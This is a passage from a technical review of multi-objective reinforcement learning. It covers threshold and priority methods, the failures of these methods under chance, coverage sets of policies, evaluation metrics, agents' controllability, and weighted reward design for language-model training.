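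They solve this by giving the robot a deadline. The state also includes the number of steps left, and running out of steps incurs a very large penalty. They tested this on a grid where moves sometimes slip sideways. Most cells carry a penalty of 20, and the two gateways between the halves of the grid carry penalties of 90 and 30. With a deadline of 200 steps and a failure penalty of 1,000,000, the robot went through the gateway with the lower penalty and reached its goal. However, the deadline reintroduces a finite penalty for the top priority, which the designer has to make large enough.

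### When outcomes depend on chance

Thresholds can also fail when the agent reaches its goal only some of the time. Suppose a drone delivers parcels in two legs. Its owner wants at least 85% of parcels to arrive and, subject to that, the shortest average flying time. On each leg, the slow route never loses a parcel and the fast route loses 10%. The first leg takes 12 minutes by the slow route or 4 by the fast one, and the second takes 10 or 6. A lost parcel ends the run.

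| First leg | Second leg | Parcels that arrive | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 100% | 22 |
| Slow | Fast | 90% | 18 |
| Fast | Slow | 90% | 13 |
| Fast | Fast | 81% | 9.4 |

The best of these policies takes the fast route on the first leg and the slow route on the second, but thresholded Q-learning doesn't find it. At the start of the second leg, the fast route has a 90% chance of success, which is above the threshold, so the agent always takes it. Taking the fast route on the first leg as well would reduce the overall chance of success to 81%, which is below the threshold, so the agent has to take the slow route first, which gives 90%. The resulting policy takes 18 minutes and delivers no more parcels than the best policy, which takes 13.

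The result is worse if storms close the slow route on the first leg. The agent still takes the fast route on the second leg, because its 90% delivery rate is above the 85% threshold, and only 81% of parcels arrive overall. Taking the slow route on the second leg would have met the threshold. The local test covers only the risk still to come, while the owner's threshold applies to all runs, including those that failed on the first leg.

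*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) first reported this kind of failure. It shows that when state transitions are random, such methods may fail to find the policy with the best scalarised expected return (SER) and may settle on one that another policy dominates. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021) continued this work in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, using a small test problem called Space Traders. They found that the best policy depends on whether chance affects the rewards or the transitions, and on whether the user wants to optimise SER or expected scalarised return (ESR). For the drone, an 85% threshold makes sense only for an average over many runs, because a single parcel either arrives or doesn't.

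One of the remedies Vamplew and Foale describe adds accumulated rewards to the state, but counts the expected reward of each transition instead of the reward the agent received. This helps when rewards are random, but not in the drone example, because the drone has received no reward by the end of the first leg, whichever route it took.

The designer can supply the missing information by changing the reward. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of −1 at the moment a parcel is lost, and the state records the average of this penalty for the chosen route, including the runs in which the parcel was lost. A drone that took the fast route then starts the second leg with −0.1. Another fast leg would bring the total to −0.2, below the limit of −0.15, so it takes the slow route. A drone that took the slow route starts with 0 and can take the fast route next without breaking the limit. Both plans now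 meet the limit, and the agent chooses the one that takes 13 minutes.

In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes of this kind, both new reward designs and modified algorithms, solve the problem. They also examined how much of the trouble comes from noisy value estimates, and concluded that noise seriously harms the stability and convergence of these methods.

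In the drone example, with a constant learning rate of 0.1, noise typically shifts an estimated 90% chance of success by about 7 percentage points. The estimate therefore often falls below 85%, and the agent switches routes on the second leg each time it does. The values the agent has learned for the first leg then describe a policy it no longer follows. A smaller learning rate reduces these shifts but slows training.

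Comparing whole policies avoids the local test. Tercan and Prabhu point out that a problem with prioritised thresholds reduces to a series of constrained MDPs. The designer first checks whether any policy meets the first threshold, then whether any meets the first two, and so on until no policy meets them all. If the drone may randomise, the best policy always takes the fast route on the first leg and takes it on the second leg 56% of the time. This policy delivers exactly 85% of parcels in an average of 11 minutes.

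### Training the policy directly

The filter also requires the agent to compare all its actions one by one, which is impossible for a robot that can apply any amount of force to a joint. Rietz and colleagues (2024) extended prioritised action values to such problems with prioritised soft Q-decomposition. According to *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a competing method, prioritised soft Q-decomposition needs a computationally intensive grid search over actions and can fail when the objectives' values differ in scale. For example, a difference of 1 may be trivial for an objective whose values run into the thousands but decisive for one whose values range from 0 to 2.

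Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself, so they don't need to list the actions. In the version by Skalse and colleagues, the agent first improves objective 1 until it stops rising, at *k*₁. It then maximises objective 2 while keeping objective 1 at or above *k*₁ − τ. An adjustable penalty enforces this limit, as in a constrained MDP, but the limit comes from the agent's own best result, so the designer doesn't have to know what level of safety is achievable. The algorithm runs both stages at the same time, with slower learning rates for lower priorities. It has the same guarantees as the algorithm it extends, so if that algorithm finds only a local optimum, this one does too.

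Skalse and colleagues compared their two approaches with three methods for constrained problems, running each algorithm ten times in each of three environments. When an agent had to balance a pole on a cart without leaving a safe region, the version based on action values earned the most reward of the safer methods. On a large grid where one move in ten went in a random direction, the same version was the safest but never earned any reward. This may be because the random moves gave nearly every action a slightly different risk, so objective 2 rarely affected which action the agent chose. The policy-gradient versions were about as safe as two of the competing methods and earned the most reward.

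In the third environment, a car had to cross a busy intersection. Every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random, but all of them got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. The result is consistent with strict priority, since objective 2 should decide when nothing improves objective 1. But a user whose first priority was avoiding collisions would probably prefer a car that stays parked to one that reaches its destination more often without crashing any less.

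### Projecting one objective's gradient

Another way to protect a higher priority is to change the direction of each update. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters improves it fastest. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the gradient of objective 1 is (1, 0) and the gradient of objective 2 is (−1, 1). Following the second gradient would harm objective 1, but removing the harmful part leaves (0, 1), which still improves objective 2 and, for a very small step, leaves objective 1 unchanged.

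A sideways step of finite size can still lower a higher-priority objective. If objective 1 is −*x*² − *y*² and the policy is at (1, 0), a sideways step of 0.1 lowers it from −1 to −1.01. Tercan and Prabhu therefore require each update to point at least slightly in the direction that improves the higher-priority objectives. Their algorithm works on the most important objective that is below its threshold and adjusts the update to protect higher-priority objectives. In a maze where the first priority was to avoid bad tiles, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. When the first priority was to reach the goal, as in the case where thresholded Q-learning fails, 4 of 10 did. In a third task with six objectives, both thresholded Q-learning and the plain sideways projection failed, and the new method succeeded only with a suitable safety margin.

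LPPG-RL, the method of Qiu and colleagues, uses the plain projection but varies which objective it works on. Each update has five steps:

1. The agent collects some runs and records the reward for each objective separately.
2. It computes the gradient of each objective.
3. It draws a number *N* at random, from 1 to the number of objectives, and ignores all priorities below the *N*th.
4. It finds the direction closest to the gradient of objective *N* that doesn't reduce any of the objectives from 1 to *N*, to a first approximation.
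5. If no such direction exists, it lowers *N* by 1 and tries again. Otherwise it updates the policy in that direction.

With more than two objectives, removing the conflict with one gradient can create a conflict with another. The agent therefore uses Dykstra's projection, which goes through the objectives repeatedly until the update direction stops changing. With three objectives, this took 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18.3 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver. The speed advantage disappeared at around 100 objectives.

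Qiu and colleagues tested LPPG-RL on a simulated map with an obstacle between the start and two goals. The priorities were to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle, reach the green goal and reach the red goal, in that order. The table gives average scores over ten training runs, and higher is better in every column:

| Method | On the map | Obstacle | Green goal | Red goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu's projection | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
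| Skalse and colleagues' policy gradient | 100 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| LPPG-RL without the random draw | 98 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| LPPG-RL | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

Qiu and colleagues counted only LPPG-RL as completing all four tasks. Without the random draw, training concentrated on the lowest priority, and the agent learned to reach the red goal instead of the green one. In a simpler task with one goal, only LPPG-RL avoided the obstacle.

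However, if the priorities are applied strictly, LPPG-RL ranks last in this table because it has the lowest score for staying on the map. The policy-gradient agent, which drives through the obstacle, ranks first. Qiu and colleagues attribute LPPG-RL's small shortfall to random exploration that remained at the end of training. That is reasonable, but the favourable verdict then depends on treating 96 and 100 as a tie. Their evaluation therefore has an implicit tolerance, even though they set the method's own tolerance to 0 in these experiments. With that implicit tolerance, the choice between LPPG-RL and Tercan and Prabhu's method depends on whether 587 and 631 also count as a tie. The results of Tercan and Prabhu's method also depend on its thresholds, which Qiu and colleagues found hard to set.

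Qiu and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid whose priorities were, in order, to stay upright, move forward and save energy. LPPG-RL scored 108 for moving forward, against 62 for an algorithm that used a weighted sum, and its energy use was 16 instead of 27. But it scored 543 instead of 571 for staying upright, the top priority. They attribute this to the random draw, which devotes only part of the training to that objective. Scores varied enough between the five training runs that this difference may be due to chance. Either way, the results don't show that the method protects its first priority better than a weighted sum does.

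The theory has a gap as well. The proof that no objective gets worse limits the step size to

2(**g**_i · **d**) / (L_i‖**d**‖²)

for every objective *i* in the draw, where **g**_i is its gradient, **d** the direction of the update and L_i a measure of how sharply the objective curves. When two objectives conflict, the projection typically makes **g**_i · **d** zero for the higher priority, as in the example with (1, 0) and (0, 1). The largest permitted step is then also zero. The guarantee is therefore empty in the cases where priorities matter, and this is the weakness that Tercan and Prabhu's safety margin addresses.

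### Recognising the failures

Most of these failures do not appear in a plot of total reward, but a user can detect them by recording each objective separately and comparing the agent with one trained only on objective 1.

| What the user sees | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is the same with and without objective 2 | The tolerance is too small, or no action reaches the threshold | Count how many actions pass the first filter in each state |
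| Objective 1 is well below the comparison agent's result | Small concessions add up over the run | Divide the shortfall by 1/(1 − γ) and compare it with the tolerance |
| Runs reach the time limit while the estimated value of objective 1 stays high | The agent keeps postponing the goal | Compare the estimate at the start with the returns of finished runs |
| Each choice passes the threshold, but the average over runs misses it | The test ignores risks already taken | Simulate whole policies from the start |
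| The threshold is met, but objective 2 is poor | The agent takes its risks at the wrong stage | Swap the cautious and risky choices and simulate again |
| The policy keeps switching late in training | Noise moves estimates across a threshold or tolerance | Lower the learning rate and see whether the switching stops |
| Objective 2 improves while objective 1 stays at the level of a random agent | The agent never learned objective 1 | Train on objective 1 alone and see whether it improves |

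## Training many policies when the trade-off is not yet known

Sometimes designers cannot set the weights, thresholds or priorities before training. A city that buys pollution credits learns their price each morning, and a committee planning a train line wants to see its options before choosing between them. In both cases the designer needs several policies, or one policy that takes the trade-off as an input.

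### How many policies are enough

The size of a coverage set depends on the class of utility functions it has to serve and on whether policies may choose at random. The table shows which sites are enough for a mine with sites A, worth (10, 0), B, worth (4, 4), and C, worth (0, 10):

| What the designer knows about the utility | Random choice allowed? | Sites needed |
|---|---|---|
| It is a weighted sum with unknown positive weights | Either | A, C |
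| It increases with the averages (SER) | No | A, B, C |
| It increases with the averages (SER) | Yes | A, C, and a coin |
| It increases with the totals of each run (ESR) | Either | A, B, C |

A set of policies that covers all positive weights is a convex coverage set, and one that covers all increasing utilities of the averages is a Pareto coverage set. If the owner can choose between policies at random, the mine's Pareto front is infinite because it includes every mixture of A and C, but the owner can produce any of these mixtures by storing only A and C. Hayes and colleagues note that a finite convex coverage set always exists when there are finitely many states and actions, even if policies can randomise.

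Under ESR, the coin doesn't replace B, because a toss between A and C never has a higher average utility than the better of the two, and some owners prefer B to both. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) therefore defines coverage sets separately for SER and ESR. It also notes that coverage sets are not unique and that finding the smallest one is difficult.

When single runs matter, the designer has to compare whole distributions of returns. In *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023) start from stochastic dominance, which compares returns against every list of thresholds, and add the condition that the dominating policy must be strictly better on at least one objective taken alone. The policies that no other policy dominates in this way form the distributional undominated set, which includes the whole Pareto front. A convex version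 leaves out policies that a mixture of others dominates, but it still includes every policy that is optimal for some weighting of the objectives.

The paper's motivating example is a patient whose utility is a treatment's efficacy multiplied by its comfort. One treatment gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives (0.45, 0.45). The first has higher averages, but its expected utility is 0, compared with 0.2025 for the second. The distributional set keeps the second treatment, which this patient prefers and a Pareto front would leave out.

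However, the set isn't guaranteed to include the best policy for this patient. Röpke and colleagues prove that, for two objectives, it does so for people for whom extra comfort never becomes more valuable as efficacy rises. When utility is the product of the two, extra comfort does become more valuable, and the test has the same weakness as ordinary stochastic dominance. For example, it rejects a coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) in favor of one between (1.01, 0) and (0, 1), although this patient prefers the first.

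### Why the number of policies can explode

Suppose the mine owner must assign one delivery a day to either of two clients. The first delivery is 1 unit, and each later one is twice the size of the one before. After ten days, the owner has divided 1,023 units between the clients, and each of the 1,024 possible plans divides them differently. A plan can give one client more only by giving the other less, so no plan dominates another and all 1,024 are Pareto-optimal. Each further day doubles the number of Pareto-optimal plans. A convex coverage set needs only two plans, the ones that give everything to a single client.

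Restricting the utility to weighted sums doesn't always help this much. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) use a test problem in which an agent walks down a binary tree, turning left or right at each fork, and picks the fruit at the end. Each fruit contains different amounts of six nutrients and is the best choice for some weighting of them. The convex coverage set therefore includes every fruit, so it has 32 for a tree with five levels of forks, 64 for six levels and 128 for seven.

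Large sets are also hard for people to choose from. A designer might want to show a committee ten policies that represent the whole front, but *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) proves that selecting the best shortlist is NP-hard under three measures of how representative it is. The problem remains NP-hard even if every objective can only be 0 or 1.

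### Searching through the weights

Evenly spaced weights waste training runs, and optimistic linear support avoids this by using the results so far to choose each new weight. Chen and colleagues credit Mossalam and others with extending the method to deep reinforcement learning in 2016.

Suppose the mine has sites A, C and D, where D is worth (6, 6), but the designer doesn't know this yet. As before, *w* is the weight on objective 1:

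| Run | *w* | Best score from policies already found | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | A, scoring 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | C, scoring 10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | D, scoring 6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 6 | Nothing better than 6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 6 | Nothing better than 6 |

After the first two runs, A and C tie at *w* = 0.5. This is a corner weight, where the best known policy changes. Any undiscovered policy that would help at some weight must also help at a corner, so the algorithm only has to try the corners. Training at 0.5 finds D, which is better than A and C at that weight. This creates new corners at 0.4, where D ties with C, and at 0.6, where D ties with A. Training at these two weights finds no improvement, so the search stops with a complete convex coverage set.

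The algorithm is called "optimistic" because of how it decides which corner to try first. The best achievable score is a convex function of the weights, so between two solved weights it can't rise above the straight line joining their scores. After run 3, the line from 10 at *w* = 0 to 6 at *w* = 0.5 passes through 6.8 at *w* = 0.4, so another run there could gain at most 0.8. A designer who can accept that loss may stop after three runs.

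These guarantees hold only if each run finds the optimum for its weights. If run 3 got stuck on site A, it would score 5, the corner would appear to offer no improvement, and the search would end without finding D. The number of corners also grows quickly with the number of objectives. Yang and colleagues considered the method computationally intractable for problems with more than three objectives, so they left it out of their comparisons on those problems.

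### Reusing policies for new weights

A policy trained for one set of weights often contains parts that are useful for another. Successor features make these parts available. In this framework, each step has a list of features φ(s, a), and the reward for a task is a weighted sum of them, **w** · φ(s, a). The successor features of a policy π are its expected discounted totals of these features:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … | take *a* in *s*, then follow π].

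If the features are the objectives' rewards, this is the vector of action values. Mertens and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Alegre and others that the framework is equivalent to multi-objective reinforcement learning with a linear utility.

Once an agent has the successor features of several policies, it can evaluate each policy under new weights **w** with a dot product. It can also combine the policies by generalised policy improvement, choosing in each state the action with the highest value of **w** · ψ^π(s, a) under any stored policy π.

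For example, suppose the mine owner chooses a site on each of two days, and the agent has stored only "A on both days" and "C on both days". With equal weights, each policy scores 10. On the first day, the agent compares every first choice. Choosing D and then following "A on both days" gives (6, 6) + (10, 0) = (16, 6), which scores 11, so the agent chooses D. On the second day, D scores 6 and the others score 5, so it chooses D again. The total is (12, 12), which scores 12, although no stored policy uses D.

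If the action values are accurate, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy. It may not be optimal, because each comparison considers only one departure from a stored policy. If a much richer site were two moves away from every stored route, the first move towards it would look worthless. The agent must also have tried D during training to learn the values used for it in the example.

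In 2022, Alegre and others combined this reuse with the search through corner weights, and in 2023 they also used it to prioritise training. Both methods assume a linear utility. Mertens and colleagues point out that successor features can include a non-linear function of a single step's rewards as an extra feature, but can't in general express SER or ESR, because they combine accumulated totals only through a weighted sum.

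### One policy that takes the weights as an input

Another approach is to train a single neural network that takes the weights as input along with the state. The designer stores only one network, no matter how many policies the coverage set contains, and the user can change the weights at any time. During training, the agent draws weights at random. Because the rewards are vectors, it can also reuse each recorded step to train under different weights.

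The envelope Q-learning algorithm of Yang and colleagues shares what it learns across weights. Its network outputs a vector **Q**(s, a, **w**) for each action, and each update moves this vector towards

**r** + γ**Q**(s′, a\*, **w**\*)

where a\* and **w**\* are the action and the weights that make **w** · **Q**(s′, a′, **w**′) as large as possible. An ordinary update compares only actions and keeps **w**′ equal to **w**. Suppose the network predicts (6, 6) when its input weight on objective 1 is 0.5, but still predicts (10, 0) when it is 0.55. At 0.55, the second prediction scores 5.5 and the first scores 6. The envelope update uses the first, so a discovery made under one set of weights immediately helps at others.

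With exact calculations, repeating this update converges to a function with the best possible score for every set of weights. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and the method assumes a linear utility. Training is difficult because the best vector changes abruptly at corner weights. Training therefore starts by fitting the whole vector, then gradually shifts to fitting its weighted score, which changes continuously.

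On the fruit tree with 64 fruits, Yang and colleagues measured coverage with a score that combines the share of fruits an agent found and the share of its results that were correct. Envelope Q-learning scored 0.987 and the ordinary update scored 0.914. Both did worse with 128 fruits. On a version of Super Mario with five objectives, envelope Q-learning reached an average utility of 321, compared with 163 for the ordinary update, but the standard deviations over five runs were 147 and 78.

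A shared network could perform worse at each setting than a policy trained only for that setting. *PCHC* (2026) tested this on a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk and get up after falls, and found that the shared policy was as effective as separate policies trained with fixed weights.

### Learning for rewards that nobody has specified

Chen and colleagues start from reward-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent explores without any reward and must afterwards act well for whatever reward it receives. A weighted sum of known objectives is a special case. Their method, MORL-FB, trains two networks, **F** and **B**. The network **B** turns each state and action into a long list of numbers, and averaging **B** times the reward over recorded steps gives a code **z** for that reward:

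**z** = average of **B**(s, a)R(s, a)

The value of an action is then approximately **F**(s, a, **z**) · **z**.

The difficulty is choosing which codes to train on. The original method drew them from a normal distribution, and most had little to do with the objectives. Training only on the exact codes for weighted sums is too narrow. With two objectives, these codes all lie in one plane of a high-dimensional space, and the agent can settle on poor codes early in training. Chen and colleagues instead compute each code from a small random batch of recorded steps, which scatters the codes around the relevant ones.

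The method was tested on six simulated robot tasks with two to five objectives, using 3 million steps and five training runs for each. It had the best or nearly the best results on every task. Across 500 random sets of objective weights, it beat each competing method more than half the time.

A further test used only training weights that put all the weight on one objective or weighted all objectives equally. The two strongest competing methods became noticeably worse, while MORL-FB lost little performance. MORL-FB also transferred without retraining from a hopping robot with two objectives to versions with three and four, where the added objectives included jump height. To use a new objective, the designer must still be able to calculate its reward for the recorded steps. Chen and colleagues name exploration as the main limitation, especially in environments where rewards are rare.

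### Populations and ensembles

Training several policies side by side lets them specialise. PGMORL, which Xu and others introduced in 2020, uses evolutionary search to do this. It keeps a population of policies and uses their past progress to predict how each would improve under different weights. It then trains the most promising combinations of policy and weights, adds the results to the population and repeats. The predictions steer training towards gaps in the Pareto front, but they don't guarantee that the population will cover it.

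Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, keep a small number of basis policies. After each batch of runs, the algorithm estimates the score every basis policy would get on each run under that run's weights. It assigns the run to the policy with the highest estimate, and each policy learns only from the runs assigned to it. This prevents data collected for speed, for example, from disturbing a policy that is learning to save energy. When a user supplies weights, one basis policy is enough, because a mixture's weighted score is an average of its policies' scores and cannot exceed the best of them.

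In the theory, a coefficient Γ measures how much the K basis policies conflict. It is 0 if they all visit the same states and take the same actions equally often, and it can reach K − 1 if they have nothing in common. The bound on the total loss during learning grows with the square root of 1 + Γ. This bound assumes that the optimal visit frequencies for any weights are a mixture of those of the basis policies.

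That assumption fits some problems much better than others. In a small tabular problem, the average error of the approximation fell from 0.186 with 3 basis policies to 0.0001 with 21. On a simulated hopping robot, it fell only from 0.443 with 3 to 0.231 with 15. In another experiment, moving two goals apart raised Γ from 0 to 0.74 and then to 1.00, and the benefit of routing rose with it, from 0 to 5.8 and then to 36. Γ alone can't explain the sixfold increase in benefit between the last two settings.

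The table gives the hypervolume for three robots:

| Method | Half-cheetah (millions) | Hopper (tens of millions) | Ant (tens of millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGMORL | 0.11 | 1.23 | 0.17 |
| Q-Pensieve, one conditioned policy | 4.85 | 1.61 | 1.83 |
| GPI-LS, the 2023 method by Alegre and others | 5.00 | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| Ensemble with random assignment | 3.17 | 1.56 | 1.81 |
| Routed ensemble | 5.17 | 1.83 | 2.03 |

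Routing has the best average in each column. The comparison with random assignment is the most informative because both ensembles have the same number of policies. Routing makes a large difference on the half-cheetah. On the other two robots, the margins are smaller and comparable to the variation between runs. Three to five basis policies gave the best results.

### Reaching policies that no weights select

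All the methods so far use weighted sums, so they would miss site B in a mine with only sites A, B and C. Pareto Q-learning, by Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), stores a set of undominated vectors for each state and action instead of one value. It updates the set by adding the immediate reward to each discounted vector achievable from the next state, then discarding the dominated results.

Suppose the owner again chooses a site on each of two days. The possible totals are (20, 0), (14, 4), (10, 10), (8, 8), (4, 14) and (0, 20). The algorithm discards only (8, 8), which (10, 10) dominates. It keeps (14, 4), the total from choosing A and B once each, although no weights select it. To obtain this total, an agent that chose B on the first day subtracts (4, 4) from (14, 4), which leaves (10, 0), and chooses A on the second day.

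This method works well when outcomes are predictable. If chance decides the next state, the agent needs a plan for each possibility. Two possible next states with ten vectors each give 100 combinations, and ten possible next states give 10 billion. The method is therefore suited to small problems. Röpke and colleagues extended it to store distributions of returns, which requires even more storage.

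Pareto Conditioned Networks, by Reymond and others (2022), treat the problem as classification, which avoids storing sets. The network receives the state and the return that the user wants, and it learns to predict which action led to that return in past runs. If choosing B once led to (4, 4), the network chooses B when the user asks for (4, 4). But it can't distinguish returns that an action reliably produces from returns that occurred by chance. If an action gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, the network learns from the runs that returned (10, 0) to choose that action whenever the user asks for (10, 0), and half of those requests will fail. The method also can't produce returns far better than those it has found by exploring.

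A divide-and-conquer method that Röpke and others published in 2025 gives a stronger guarantee. It splits the search for the front into a series of constrained single-objective problems. In the mine with A, B and C, it would start with A and C, check whether any policy is better than (0, 0) on both objectives, and find B. This leaves two regions to check, policies better than (4, 0) on both objectives and policies better than (0, 4) on both. Neither contains a policy, apart from B on the edge of each, so the search ends. At each stage, the unexplored regions limit how far any undiscovered policy can be from the ones already found. Like optimistic linear support, the method relies on a solver that solves each problem correctly.

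A conditioned policy can also reach such points if its inputs are the weights of a Chebyshev utility, which measures the largest weighted shortfall from a reference point. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) study a smooth version of this utility in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove under mild conditions that each set of weights has exactly one best value vector, and that a small change in the weights moves this vector only slightly.

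Weighted sums lack this property. In the mine with A, C and D, raising the weight on objective 1 past 0.6 switches the choice directly from D to A. An ordinary Chebyshev utility with a reference point of (11, 11) can select results in between if the owner can choose at random. For example, weights of 8 and 3 select an even mixture of A and D, with value (8, 3), because multiplying its shortfalls of 3 and 8 by those weights gives 24 for both. A network can approximate gradual changes like this more easily than jumps. Kubo and colleagues also give an algorithm for the tabular case whose distance from the optimal utility shrinks in proportion to 1/*k* after *k* updates.

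### Scoring a set of policies

Hypervolume is the most common measure of a set. The designer chooses a reference point worse than all the results, and the hypervolume is the size of the region between that point and the front. Expected utility is the average score of the best policy in the set over randomly drawn weights. The table applies both to the mine, with weights drawn uniformly:

| Set | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | From (−1, −1) | From (−2, −2) | Expected utility |
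|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0 | 21 | 44 | 7.5 |
| B | 16 | 25 | 36 | 4 |
| A, C, D | 36 | 57 | 80 | 7.6 |

Measured from (0, 0), the full set scores 36. All of this comes from D, whose rectangle is 6 by 6, because the rectangles for A and C each have a side of length 0. Measured from (−1, −1), D contributes 49 and A and C add 4 each, for a total of 57.

A set that completely dominates another always has the larger hypervolume, which is the measure's main advantage. When neither set dominates, the result can depend on the reference point. For example, B has a larger hypervolume than the pair A and C when the reference point is (−1, −1), but a smaller one when it is (−2, −2). *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) adds that hypervolume favours the middle of the front and takes a lot of computation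 when there are many objectives.

Expected utility is easier to interpret but has different weaknesses. Adding D to A and C raises it by only 0.1, although a user with equal weights gains 20%. Adding B to A and C wouldn't raise it, because the measure assumes a linear utility. Finding policies in the concave parts of a front therefore doesn't improve an algorithm's score.

Expected utility, as usually defined, also assumes that the user always gets the best policy in the set. Suppose an agent chooses correctly when D is best but confuses A with C everywhere else. Its set still has an expected utility of 7.6, but its users would receive an average of 2.8. Chen and colleagues avoid this error by scoring what the agent does when given each set of weights.

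Some papers also report sparsity, the average squared gap between neighbouring results, where lower is supposed to be better. It is 52 for A, C and D, and 200 for A and C alone. But a cluster of almost identical policies has a sparsity near 0, so an agent can score well without offering a real choice. Sparsity is therefore most useful alongside hypervolume. In *PCHC*, for instance, a new way of feeding the weights into the network slightly improved both measures on fall recovery, raising hypervolume from 306 to 314 and lowering sparsity from 3,494 to 3,211.

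### What shared benchmarks settled

In 2023, Felten and others released MO-Gymnasium, a collection of environments with vector rewards, and MORL-Baselines, a library of algorithms to run on them. Researchers can now test on the same tasks through the same interface without reimplementing every competing method. Chen and colleagues took seven of their comparison methods from the library, but they still had to choose a reference point for each task and extend the library's version of PGMORL, which supports only two objectives.

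Results for the same algorithm can still differ widely between papers. Yang and colleagues reported that envelope Q-learning had almost complete coverage of a fruit tree with 64 fruits, but in tests by Zhang and colleagues it found 30, while the routed ensemble found 64. On Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine trades time against the value of ten treasures, envelope Q-learning had almost complete coverage in the original tests but found only one solution in the newer ones. Yang and colleagues had made sure that their map's front had no dents, so a different map could explain the gap on Deep Sea Treasure. Differences in training or implementation may explain the gap on the fruit tree. A large gain over a baseline is therefore more convincing when the baseline performs about as well as it did in its original paper.

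Slow software is another limitation. De las Heras Molins and colleagues argue that it has confined most tests to simple environments and short training. They released a faster toolkit, PufferMO, and used it to study whether agents conditioned on preference weights behave according to those weights.

### Whether agents follow the weights they receive

A user who raises the weight on safety expects safer behaviour. De las Heras Molins and colleagues use the term controllability for how reliably an agent meets this expectation. They give the agent many sets of weights and, for each objective, calculate the correlation between the ranking of its weights and the ranking of the agent's returns on it. A value of 1 means that a higher weight always brings a higher return, 0 means that there is no relationship, and −1 means that a higher weight always brings a lower return.

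They compared a conditioned agent with two agents that receive no weights, one of which is an ordinary agent with a single reward. They trained each 30 times on three games, selected the best runs by game performance and return, and tested the conditioned agent with 30 evenly spaced sets of weights. The table compares the conditioned agent with the ordinary one. MOBA is a battle game between two teams.

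| Game | Hypervolume, ordinary | Hypervolume, conditioned | Expected utility, ordinary | Expected utility, conditioned | Correlations for the three objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.33 | 0.37 | 2.31 | 1.69 | 0.52, 0.74, 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | 1.99 | 1.97 | −0.16, −0.66, 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | 5.68 | 5.82 | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |

In two of the three games, the agent that can't respond to weights has the higher hypervolume and expected utility, so neither measure can show whether an agent is controllable. The separate correlations also reveal problems that an average would hide. In Snake, the agent responds almost perfectly to the weight on avoiding death, but raising the weight on eating corpses makes it eat fewer. The researchers suspect that the reward was badly designed. In Tetris, where all three correlations are high, they changed the weights halfway through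 a game to reward only rotation, and the agent soon began rotating pieces much more often.

Some earlier papers measured the match between weights and returns by the angle between the two vectors, which doesn't show the direction of an error. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for conditioned policies, includes a score based on correlation, but de las Heras Molins and colleagues say this score combines all the objectives into one number.

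In MOBA, users would do better on average with the ordinary agent, even though it ignores their weights. Its returns hardly vary, so its expected utility of 2.31 is close to what a user with random weights would receive. The conditioned agent's expected utility of 1.69 is calculated as if it always picked the best of its own policies, so its users would receive at most that on average. This result is less favourable to conditioning than the one in *PCHC*, and it suggests that the performance lost by sharing one network depends on the task.

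Rank correlation also has weaknesses as a target. In the mine with A, C and D, a perfect agent tested at eleven evenly spaced weights has a correlation of only 0.94, because several weights lead to the same site. An agent whose return is (*w*, 1 − *w*) has a correlation of 1, although D dominates every return it gets.

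## Training language models on several rewards

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After training it on text, developers usually improve the model by reinforcement learning. The model responds to a prompt, a program or another model scores the response, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A response often gets several scores. For example, an answer to a maths problem can be scored for correctness, brevity and following a set format, and a chat reply for helpfulness and harmlessness.

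Developers usually add the scores up. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a review, describes multi-objective methods as combining the objectives in a weighted sum. One of its examples is the model Kimi k1.5, whose developers added a weighted length reward to the other scores. For training models to write code, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, add seven components:

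R = 0.05 format + 0.05 syntax + 0.05 compiles + 0.25 runs + 0.60 passes all tests + 0.30 similarity to a reference solution + 0.20 speed

Speed counts only if the program passes every test. A program that fails a test can score at most 0.70, and one that passes them all scores at least 0.95. This weighted sum therefore ranks any program that passes every test above any program that fails one, whatever their other scores.

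### Why one number is enough for a single response

All of these scores arrive when the response is complete. If they are r₁ to r_n and *u* is any utility function, the developer can pay the single reward

R = *u*(r₁, …, r_n)

at the last token. Its expected value is the average utility of single runs, which is ESR. A developer with an ESR preference therefore doesn't need a vector reward, however irregular *u* is. The agent doesn't need an augmented state either, because a language model's state is the whole text so far, which already contains whatever the scores depend on. This is the tree-shaped environment that Skalse and Abate describe, in which only one path leads to each final state.

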